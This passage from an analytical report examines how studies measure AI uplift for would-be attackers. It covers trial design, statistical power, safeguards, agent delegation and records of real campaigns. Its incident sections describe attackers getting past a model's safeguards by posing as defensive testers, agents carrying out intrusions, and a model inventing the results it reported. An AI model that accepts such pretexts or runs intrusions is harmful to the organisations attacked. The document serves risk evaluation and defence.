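Uplift is always relative to what the control group can use. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described control groups that had basic web search, other software, or even access to human experts. The same model could produce a large uplift over a group with basic web search and none over a group with access to experts.

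Search engines now display answers written by AI, so participants in a control group limited to web search may get help from a language model without breaking any rule. Blocking those answers makes the comparison cleaner but less like the way people now work.

The right control group depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the threat needs a control group with no AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may learn more from a control group that uses the best model already available, because attackers would still have that model if the new one were withheld.

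### Why can the speed of finishers mislead?

Comparing completion times only among people who finish a task can make AI appear to slow people down when it actually helps them. Suppose 100 people attempt a task without AI and another 100 attempt it with AI. Without AI, only the 20 most skilled people finish, in an average of two hours. With AI, 20 equally skilled people finish in an average of 1.5 hours, and 30 less skilled people, who would have failed without it, finish in an average of four. The average for all 50 finishers with AI is three hours, an hour longer than the average without AI, even though AI helped every one of them.

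This may be why NeuroGrid's AI teams were slightly slower on average, according to Help Net Security, even though a larger share of them solved at least one challenge. RAND's speed figures have the same weakness.

A safer measure is the share of all participants who have finished by a given time. In the example, that share at the end of the session is 20 per cent without AI and 50 per cent with it. The data must therefore include people who fail. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how people repair insecure code, records a timeout for anyone who submits nothing within 30 minutes.

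Wan and colleagues plotted the share of phases that people completed within a given number of minutes of starting them. The curves include failures, but only in phases that people reached. If AI helps weaker participants reach the difficult phases, their failures there lower the curve for the AI session.

### Is the comparison fair?

In Meta's trial, everyone worked without Llama in the first hour and with it in the second. Comparing participants with themselves removes the effect of differences in skill between them, but the fixed order mixes the effect of AI with the effect of having already spent an hour on a similar task. Non-experts completed 22 per cent more phases in the second hour. If practice alone had led them to complete 10 per cent more, AI would have added only about 11 per cent to that (1.22 / 1.10 ≈ 1.11).

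Wan and colleagues mention two possible distortions besides practice, both of which would make AI look less useful. Some participants may have rushed the second hour because it ran into scheduled meetings. Others may have hesitated to interrupt Llama's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. Nobody knows which of these effects was largest, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

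Researchers can cancel out a simple practice effect by having half of the participants start with AI. For that half, the measured difference is u − d rather than u + d, so averaging the two orders gives u. *Helpful or Harmful?* also balances the tasks. Each participant repaired two programs with AI and two without, and across all participants every program appeared in both conditions. IARPA (2025), a US agency that funds intelligence research, describes a similar precaution in an experiment on attackers' psychology, in which 34 participants attacked a simulated network in two one-hour sessions. The order of conditions was assigned pseudo-randomly, and each session had different missions to limit learning.

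The cancellation fails if people learn different things in the two conditions. Someone who watches the AI choose a tool in the first hour can choose the same tool without AI in the second, which raises the unaided score and hides some of the uplift. RAND avoided this by assigning each participant to only one condition, but such a trial needs more people because differences in skill between participants add noise.

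Random assignment doesn't stop people in the control group from secretly using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted uplift trials with drug trials, in which the control group probably can't get the drug. In an uplift trial, the control group can easily open a chatbot in a browser. If a quarter of them did so and benefited as much as the AI group, a true uplift of 20 points would be measured as 15. People in the AI group can also pass on what they learned to friends in the control group, especially in a class or a workplace. Paying people for success makes their effort more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

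Participants also know whether they have AI, so researchers cannot use the equivalent of a placebo. People with AI may persist because they expect to succeed, and people without it may give up because they feel disadvantaged. This could explain part of the "onboarding" uplift that Aguirre and colleagues found. It is an error if the trial is meant to measure how good the model's advice is, but not if it is meant to measure the full effect of having AI, which includes an attacker's confidence in it.

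Contests don't even randomly assign who uses AI. NeuroGrid's organisers controlled only the challenges, though Help Net Security suggests that the contest may have produced the largest "controlled dataset" of its kind.

### How many people does a trial need?

Even a fair trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Paskov and colleagues leave such statistical problems out of their framework because their interviewees mostly raised other difficulties, but sample size is central to interpreting the results from RAND and Meta.

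The power of a trial is its chance of producing a significant result when AI really has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, and they usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the completion rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

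RAND's estimate for novices on the easiest chain was an uplift of 18 points. Assume that 10 per cent of novices would finish without AI, so that 28 per cent would finish with it. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.2016) / 0.18² ≈ 71 people per group.

RAND's 18-point estimate is for novices alone. All 157 participants would make two groups of about 78, just enough to detect an uplift of that size reliably. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the trial had only about a 55 per cent chance of detecting it. The chance also depends on how many novices could finish without AI. If 40 per cent could, the trial would need about 117 novices per group, and with only 39, its chance of detecting the uplift would be about 37 per cent.

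Small effects need far larger trials because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, the same 5-point gain that RAND estimated for technical participants, would take about 680 people per group. A trial also needs more people if the control group cheats. If a quarter of the controls in the 71-person calculation secretly used AI, their completion rate would rise to 14.5 per cent, and the trial would need about 140 people per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

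A result that is "not significant" therefore does not show that AI has no effect. Suppose that four of 39 novices finish without AI and eight of 39 finish with it. The estimated uplift is about 10 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −6 to 26 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes an uplift that would more than triple the completion rate. For a decision about safety, the top of the interval matters more than whether it includes zero.

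Very small trials can rarely produce a statistically significant result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. If a trial had four people in each group and scored each person as pass or fail, an exact test would give a significant result for uplift only if all four people with AI passed and all four without it failed.

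Small trials also exaggerate the effects they do detect. If AI help truly raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, a trial with 39 people per group needs an observed difference of about 16 points to reach significance. Any significant result would overstate the true 10-point uplift by more than half.

Testing many outcomes creates the opposite risk, which is finding an effect that doesn't exist. Three attack chains and two skill groups give six comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant at the 5 per cent threshold 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). A standard correction divides the threshold by six, which raises the number of people needed per group from 71 to about 109.

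### Are volunteers like criminals?

Researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of criminals, so they recruit employees or students. Tang and colleagues paid each person $10 for a study that lasted about 24.5 hours, so money is very unlikely to have been the participants' main motive, though it may be a criminal's. A criminal may also have weeks for an attack, whereas Meta's volunteers had one hour per session and meetings to attend, and participants in RAND's trial had eight hours.

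Greater persistence among participants can either increase or reduce the uplift from AI. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success on each attempt from 5 to 10 per cent, and attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 7 points |

A trial that allows one attempt would understate the uplift for someone who tries ten times. For someone who tries 50 times, AI makes little difference to eventual success, though it still saves a lot of work. In the Los Alamos study, which had five people in each group, three people with AI and one without it succeeded at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, so the gap fell from 40 percentage points to 20. That change reflects a difference of one participant and could easily be chance.

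The average uplift in a trial also depends on how skilled the participants are at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably gain little, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. If AI adds 30 points for experienced users and 5 points for everyone else, the average uplift is 10 points when one participant in five is experienced and 25 points when four in five are. Tang and colleagues gave participants a two-minute training video, which is enough to explain an interface but probably not to teach someone how to direct a model through a long attack.

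In a small trial, uneven skill between the groups can also bias the comparison. If half of the available volunteers are experienced AI users and they are randomly assigned to two groups of 39, the groups' shares of experienced users will differ by at least 20 percentage points in about one trial in 13.

### Should the model have its safeguards?

In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40 per cent, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that refusals made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured how much help people could get from models with safeguards, and models without them might have helped more.

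It is unclear how much more participants could have done if the model had not refused some of their requests. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be misleading, because a person who gets further into an attack has more reason to ask for something the model will refuse. Participants who met refusals could even have done better on average, even though the refusals held them back.

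A trial should keep the safeguards on if it is meant to measure what ordinary customers can do with a product as sold. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices still gained substantially on computer-based biology tasks despite the models' existing safeguards.

Testers should switch off a model's safeguards when attackers are likely to be able to do the same, or when the developer needs to know how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, so testing it only with the safeguards on would give false reassurance. Meta assessed uplift from Llama 3 405B without the separate filter it recommends for blocking requests for help with attacks. Trials without safeguards are also useful for models that outsiders can't download. AISI's tests suggest that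 open-weight models are only a few months behind these models, so the results can help forecast what will soon be freely available.

A trial with three groups can answer both questions. One group has no AI, one has the model with its safeguards, and one has the model without them. The difference between the two AI groups is the uplift that the safeguards prevent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with three groups, which tested both an ordinary Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful. The trial had 30 participants, all experts, and found no significant uplift. With about ten people per group, it could have detected only a very large difference.

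### What if the model changes?

A developer can update a chatbot without telling its users. The interviewee who worked on the cybersecurity study said that public models could run code and install tools when the team designed it. Later the same model started refusing far more often, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

If a model update affects all participants with AI equally, the trial still compares the groups fairly, but the product being tested changes partway through. Suppose uplift is 20 points before the update and 4 points after it, and half of the participants take part before the update and half after. The trial's estimate will be 12 points, which is wrong for both versions. The problem is worse if the researchers also compare novices with experts and most of the novices took part before the update, because the change in the model would then look like a difference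 between novices and experts.

Long trials are more prone to this problem, and RAND's trial ran for five months. Participants also used five models from three developers, so the trial measured the effect of access to a mix of chatbots, not the effect of any single one.

Even if the model used in a trial never changes, it will soon be out of date. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and the results appeared on 28 May. Four weeks later, Sperisen and colleagues reported that newer models, working as agents, had solved all of the same challenges. The trial is still sound evidence about people using the chatbots of 2025, but it cannot support a claim that AI gives attackers little help today.

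Even a new trial with a newer model would be hard to compare with the old one, because people have also become better at using AI. Poor documentation makes comparison harder. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made a detailed plan. Without these details, readers can't tell whether uplift rose because the model improved or because the task was easier.

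### Can a small study teach more than a large one?

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject seeking statistical power altogether. They argue that a formal test of whether uplift occurred doesn't make sense, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather have a detailed record of how people use AI, where they make mistakes and how they recover.

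The researchers' own work shows the appeal of this approach. The difference between three first-attempt successes and one is not statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. But in preparatory sessions they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. This observation, which a completion rate would not have captured, led them to suggest that a developer could limit misuse by having a model refuse to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment.

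Hacking studies can produce the same kind of insight at lower cost because software can record every command and every message to the AI. Even a case study of one novice, such as *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, can suggest which kinds of help a larger trial should measure, for example by recording how the novice's strategy and confidence change.

Researchers need a control group to tell whether AI's help outweighs its mistakes, because participants may lose an hour to false advice and still finish sooner than they would have without AI. Small studies are also likely to miss rare successes, which matter if one success in a hundred attempts can do great damage. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that if a determined attacker has a 1 per cent chance of giving up after a failure, the group with AI should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can observe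 successes that happen about 1 per cent of the time. But a group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such success (0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300 people, so even a descriptive study needs to be large to rule out a rare danger.

They also argue that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. That is a good reason not to treat the 5 per cent threshold as a verdict on whether a model is safe, but a weaker reason to stop measuring the size of the effect. A developer choosing between stronger safeguards and a wider release needs to know whether the plausible uplift is 2 points or 40.

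## Why did people with AI fail challenges that AI agents later solved?

Almost nobody in RAND's trial completed the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours. In June 2026, RAND reported that AI agents had solved all of the same challenges, each in less than an hour. The agents used newer models, and they carried out the attacks themselves instead of advising a person. Both differences probably mattered, but RAND's two tests cannot show how much each contributed.

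### What changed between RAND's two tests?

Sperisen and colleagues ran the challenges with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which lets a model work as an agent on the user's computer. The whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only to work around hung processes.

RAND's summary of the test does not give the number of runs, so the agents' success rate is uncertain. If they made one independent attempt at each of three attack chains and succeeded every time, their true success rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, because at that rate three successes in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time. The runs were also not all independent, because one model saved time and money by building on progress another model had already made on a target.

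| | Trial with people | Test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What the AI did | Gave advice and code in a chat | Ran commands and read the results |
| Who chose the next step | The participant | The agent |
| Who operated the AI | Volunteers, including novices | RAND's researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |

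The agents' operators may have affected the results more than it seems. RAND's researchers already knew these challenges, so even without giving hints, they could probably tell a hung process from a slow one, which a novice might not be able to do.

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format, researchers would need at least two more tests. One would run the 2025 models as agents. If they solved the harder chains, the models already had the ability in 2025 and the chat format was holding people back. The other would give people the 2026 models as chatbots. If those people completed the chains, better models were enough to overcome the earlier failures without a change in format.

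The university contest provides part of the first comparison, because the best agent that Tang and colleagues tested beat most human teams even though its model was no newer than the one behind the participants' chatbot. The agents' results also show how the model and the scaffold work together. The table gives the number of challenges solved, out of 17.

| Scaffold | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
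|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Proprietary agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

Moving from Haiku 3.5 in the Cybench agent to Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code adds ten solved challenges. Changing only the model or only the scaffold adds two, and then changing the other adds the remaining eight. The gain from each change depends on the other, so neither is responsible for a fixed share of the improvement. The same may be true of RAND's results.

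Opus 4.1, one of the chatbots in RAND's trial, solved eight of the 17 contest challenges when run in Claude Code. So the older models could do a fair amount as agents, though separate challenges are easier than a complete attack chain.

A scaffold can also make a large difference to a recent model. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on a simulated attack, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the testers then added a scaffold that connected the model to hacking tools and kept it on task. With it, Sonnet 5 closed a gap of 67 points and rivalled the far stronger Mythos. This is one company's own test, but the effect is much larger than a small change in method would normally produce.

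Who chose the next step may have differed less between RAND's tests than the first table suggests. In the university contest, participants typically reported the result of a command only 23 seconds after the assistant suggested it. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these participants were mainly acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. If RAND's participants did the same, the AI was already making most of the decisions, and the agent mainly sped up carrying them out.

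### Can a novice hand over the work?

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no security expertise can now solve all these challenges in under an hour, provided they can install Claude Code. They base this on an argument about delegation and did not give the agent to any novices. The earlier notation can make the argument precise.

Let q be the probability that a novice can obtain, run and instruct an agent that does not refuse the task. Let A be the agent's success rate once the novice has set it to work. If the novice then leaves the task to the agent, the success rate of novices with AI is at least qA. Subtracting H, their success rate without AI, gives

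uplift = HA − H ≥ qA − H.

This is a minimum because novices who cannot get the agent working may still solve the task another way. If they succeed as often as people without AI, the uplift is q(A − H), which is higher than the minimum by (1 − q)H. That difference is tiny for RAND's harder chains, where H was close to zero. If the agent also succeeds nearly every time, the uplift is roughly q, which RAND did not measure.

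In an invented example, 95 per cent of novices can get access to a suitable agent, 80 per cent of those can install it, and 70 per cent of those can give it a usable instruction. The agent accepts the task in 80 per cent of the remaining cases. Then

q = 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.43.

Most people get past any given obstacle, but more than half fail at one of them. If A is 0.90 and H is 0.02, the minimum uplift is about 36 percentage points. With a q of only 0.10, it would be 7 points. If 40 per cent of novices could do the task without AI, the original q would give a minimum of about −2 points. A negative minimum means only that the argument cannot establish any uplift on that task, not that AI would make people worse at it.

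### How realistic are the assumptions?

Obtaining and installing an agent is probably the easiest part. RAND accepts that some non-technical people may find installation daunting, but points out that a chatbot can help them. The NeuroGrid hacking contest gives a rough idea of how willing users cope. According to Hack The Box, 156 teams registered to use AI agents, and 120 AI teams (77 per cent) appear in the results, compared with 72 per cent of human-only teams. There is therefore no sign that connecting an agent made many teams drop out. However, these teams had chosen to use agents, and novices in general may find it harder.

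Instructing the agent well is a greater obstacle, at least in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users who seemed to be novices at the task achieved verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices abandoned it without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else.

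The true gap between novices and more expert users may be smaller. A Claude model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Verified success also required evidence such as passing tests, which novices may be less likely to ask for. By a looser measure, 77 per cent of novice sessions achieved at least part of their goal, compared with 91 to 92 per cent of sessions in the more expert groups.

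The same data suggest that knowing how to program matters less than understanding the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. A novice attacker may therefore find it harder to recognise whether an attack is making progress than to operate Claude Code. This is less of a problem in CTF challenges, where RAND's simple prompts worked, because the goal fits into one sentence and the flag proves success.

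Refusals probably affect novices more than they affected RAND's researchers. In the university contest, 91 per cent of the errors caused by safeguards were in the logs of people with little experience of using AI for security challenges. One of them asked directly for a fictional target's social security number, and the assistant refused. An agent that accepts a researcher's prompt may reject a novice's clumsier version of the same request.

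Some unskilled attackers do get past these obstacles. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who gave agents vague instructions and broke into at least 14 companies, though the agents sometimes refused his requests. This case shows that q is above zero outside the laboratory, but not how large it is, because nobody knows how many similar people tried and failed.

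The argument also depends on novices handing the task over to the AI. Before the university contest, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but under time pressure, delegation was the most common approach, and delegating to a chatbot was often not enough. Some of the weakest participants repeatedly gave the chatbot the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. This succeeded only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for inexperienced AI users overall. An agent can test an answer and try something else, which these participants mostly did not do.

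People using an agent can fail by interrupting an attack that would have succeeded or by leaving the agent alone when it is stuck. Weaker teams in NeuroGrid seem to have made the second mistake. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that Hack The Box linked these teams' unproductive loops to too little oversight and too little skill with the tools. At the university contest, a few hints from specialists were enough to rescue two failed attempts, but novices might not have known which hints to give.

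If only a fraction d of novices hand the task to the agent and leave it to work, the minimum uplift becomes dqA − H. In the invented example, a d of 0.60 would reduce the minimum from 36 to about 21 points. This assumes that leaving the agent alone does not reduce A. RAND's researchers intervened when processes hung, so the agents' success rate could be lower with a novice in charge.

RAND's conclusion is plausible for people who are comfortable installing software and who attack practice systems like those in the trial, but it is less certain for novices in general. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* reports problems of trust and dependency when a novice worked with an agent, but a case study cannot provide a value for q. RAND also considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That claim needs the further assumption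 that the agents would do as well against real systems.

### What do two biology studies add?

Two biology studies compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Both used models from around mid-2025, but their results differed greatly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all the core tasks.

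So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect, so its result does not show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

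Zhang and colleagues studied biology tasks that people could do entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be the ratio of the odds.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the AI alone, so A can be compared with HA. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

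| Task set | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average model), 0.211 (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices who used AI scored about half as high as the AI alone. The AI beat experts working without AI, who scored 0.325, but the novices did not. Someone who saw only the AI's score might have concluded that the AI would raise novices above expert level.

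The comparison is somewhat unfair to the novices, because the first two scores for AI alone seem to come from the best model on each test. A novice choosing among several models could not know which would do best. Even if the comparison exaggerates the gap, it shows why the minimum uplift cannot simply be A − H. Everyone in the AI group had access to the models, but many did not get the best available answers from them.

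On the pathogen test, novices scored 0.104 without AI and 0.413 with it, an uplift of 0.309. Copying the answers of an average model would have given them an uplift of 0.307. The delegation argument with q equal to 1 predicts the result almost exactly here.

Assisted novices did better than even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended tasks. The test conditions are another possible reason. A few participants found the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early. The models answered in a single attempt, while the novices could search the web and return to a question.

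People using AI can do worse than the AI alone if they trust it too little or too much. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83 per cent of the participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. In the university hacking contest, participants accepted almost every command the AI proposed, even when its approach was wrong. Advice to trust the AI more might have helped the first group but harmed the second.

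### Which biology study does hacking resemble?

Laboratory work includes steps that a language model cannot do for its user, such as handling cells without contaminating them. An AI working alone therefore cannot complete the whole sequence, so the delegation argument cannot establish any uplift. Hong and colleagues' participants could use the models only as advisers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

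Physical skill may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their tasks, participants and scoring also differed. Safeguards are an unlikely explanation, because Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6 per cent of their participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them. That figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, so it may include some who had trouble but did not mention it.

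In RAND's chatbot trial, as in the laboratory study, participants had to carry out the advice themselves, even though every task was on a computer. Aguirre and colleagues found the largest gains for novices on the first questions of each attack chain. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that people with AI made more progress through intermediate steps, but no more of them reached the end.

With an agent, the same challenges are more like the computer-based biology tasks, because the AI can do all the work. The case for delegation is stronger in hacking exercises in one respect, because a novice can check the result. A novice usually cannot tell whether an answer about biology is correct, and may replace a good answer with a worse one. In a CTF challenge, the novice can submit the flag to see whether it is correct, and let the agent continue until it succeeds. Agents can also check whether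 a command gave them access.

This suggests that chatbot trials are a poor guide to what novices can do with agents on practice systems. It also suggests that q, rather than the agent's skill, will increasingly limit uplift on such tasks as agents improve. A simpler product could remove some of the limits on q, such as a difficult installation, even if the model stays the same.

Real attacks only partly resemble the exercises. Even if an agent can do all the technical work, its user may still have to make decisions that can't be checked automatically, such as which company to attack or how to profit from stolen data. The man who broke into 14 companies got suggestions from his agents for making money, but the logs contain no evidence that he made any.

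## What do records of real attacks show that tests cannot?

In a test, researchers choose the participants, the target and the goal. Records of real attacks show who chooses to use AI, what they use it for, which organisations they attack and how much damage they do. But real attacks have no control group, so the records rarely show how the same attackers would have done without AI.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

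Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a campaign the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes it was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". In a case Anthropic had identified in June 2025, people still directed the operation closely.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025 and was highly confident that hackers backed by the Chinese state were behind it. They built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them.

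People chose the targets and stepped in at a few decision points. The AI explored networks, exploited weaknesses, collected login details and moved from machine to machine. It also sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own activity, two time-consuming jobs that CTF benchmarks don't score.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This gives a rough idea of how much time the group could have saved, though it does not measure uplift. If an AI takes over a share s of the work and the rest takes people as long as before, the same team can run up to 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks, which is five times as many at 80 per cent and ten times at 90 per cent.

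The real saving was probably smaller because the model made things up, so the operators had to check its results. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. If checking added human work equal to a tenth of the original total, the two figures would fall to about 3.3 and 5. They would fall further if the 80 to 90 per cent includes work that attackers had already automated with ordinary software.

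*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts about Anthropic's estimate, which outsiders cannot check without the company's logs. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, independent analysts also pointed out that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The volume of work and the way the framework coordinated it were new.

Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that AI companies, which need to raise huge sums for training, mix product announcements with alarming claims about their models. This is a reason to be cautious about the reported degree of autonomy. The report that the model invented results is easier to believe, because it does not make the product look good.

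### Attackers with little skill

The state-sponsored group involved in GTG-1002 could probably have carried out some of these attacks without AI. The man who used agents to break into at least 14 companies seems to have been much less skilled. Intrinsec's *CTI Report*, which relays findings by the research group OALabs, appears to describe the same case, though it puts the number of companies at around 15. The agent turned vague instructions such as "recon this" into specific technical work, including researching publicly known vulnerabilities and checking whether it had gained access.

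Intrinsec, a security company, concludes that knowing how to use an AI agent is now enough to run a successful campaign. The case shows that this is possible, but not how often it works. It is also hard to judge an attacker's skill from their instructions to the agent, because an expert in a hurry might write vague ones too.

The case is still informative because the researchers could read what the attacker asked for. Investigators often have only the traces left on the victim's network, which may show what the attacker did but not whether a person or an AI decided to do it.

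Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a wider range of attackers. A hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), several people seeking money and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. This claim about what the attackers could have done without AI rests on the investigators' judgement, not on a comparison.

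The hacktivist used stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Uplift trials don't show how attackers get access this way, because the researchers provide the accounts. A stolen key also makes an attacker harder to identify, since the account belongs to someone else.

### How strong is the evidence for AI in the attacks on governments?

In late 2026, the European Commission, the UK and Canada all reported attacks that they believed involved AI. The table draws on *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack* (Evans, 2026), *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) and *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (WXXI News, 2026).

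| Target | Known effects | Official wording about AI | Still unclear when officials reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (detected 22 October) | Several applications offline, most of them restored by 19 November | "an AI-generated cybercampaign" | Who attacked |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions (26 November) | Online welfare and pension services offline, but payments continued | From "suggested" to "confirming" | Who attacked, and whether AI assisted human hackers or acted by itself |
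| Canada's export-permit system (discovered 25 November) | System offline until 28 November | "appears to be" the result of AI-enabled tools | Who attacked, and whether they took any information |

The British evidence is particularly thin. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack's "speed and nature" indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was confirming it. His office used only the more cautious wording that day. The government did not say which agency had made the assessment. Speed suggests automation, but ordinary software is also fast, so speed alone cannot show that an attacker used AI.

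The attack on the Commission may be linked to a particular tool. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, reportedly detected ARTEX in the campaign. ARTEX is an open-source framework that uses a language model to run attacks largely by itself. But the CERT-EU statement that Evans quotes says ARTEX was "highly likely" to have been involved in AI-driven activity against EU bodies in general, and does not mention the attack on the Commission.

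Help Net Security also mentions recent attacks on a US financial agency and on Czech government websites, but gives no evidence that either involved AI. Counting every incident in such a list would exaggerate the role of AI.

Much of the known disruption came from precautions, as all three governments took systems offline to protect them. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* explains that restoring systems too quickly could create a bigger risk for customers. The department had found no evidence of lost customer data. An attack can therefore disrupt a public service even if the attacker never achieves their goal.

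Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used frameworks such as ARTEX, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC said the tools provided no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack, yet it also spoke of "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible if the uplift is in speed, scale and cost.

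### Which attacks are missing from the records?

Records of successful attacks cannot show how often attackers fail. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and investigators learn of eight of the successes and ten of the failures. The success rate in their records would be 8 out of 18, or 44 per cent, although the true rate is 1 per cent.

Records of real attacks also leave out those that nobody detects. The NCSC describes these frameworks' activity as "noisy", meaning easy to detect, but this may be partly because it is less likely to learn of quiet attacks. A rise in reported AI attacks could also come partly from defenders looking harder for signs of AI.

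AI developers' records also leave out models that attackers run on their own computers. The NCSC says that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step range in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished it in six or seven of ten, so an attacker who switches to an open model loses some capability, but not all of it.

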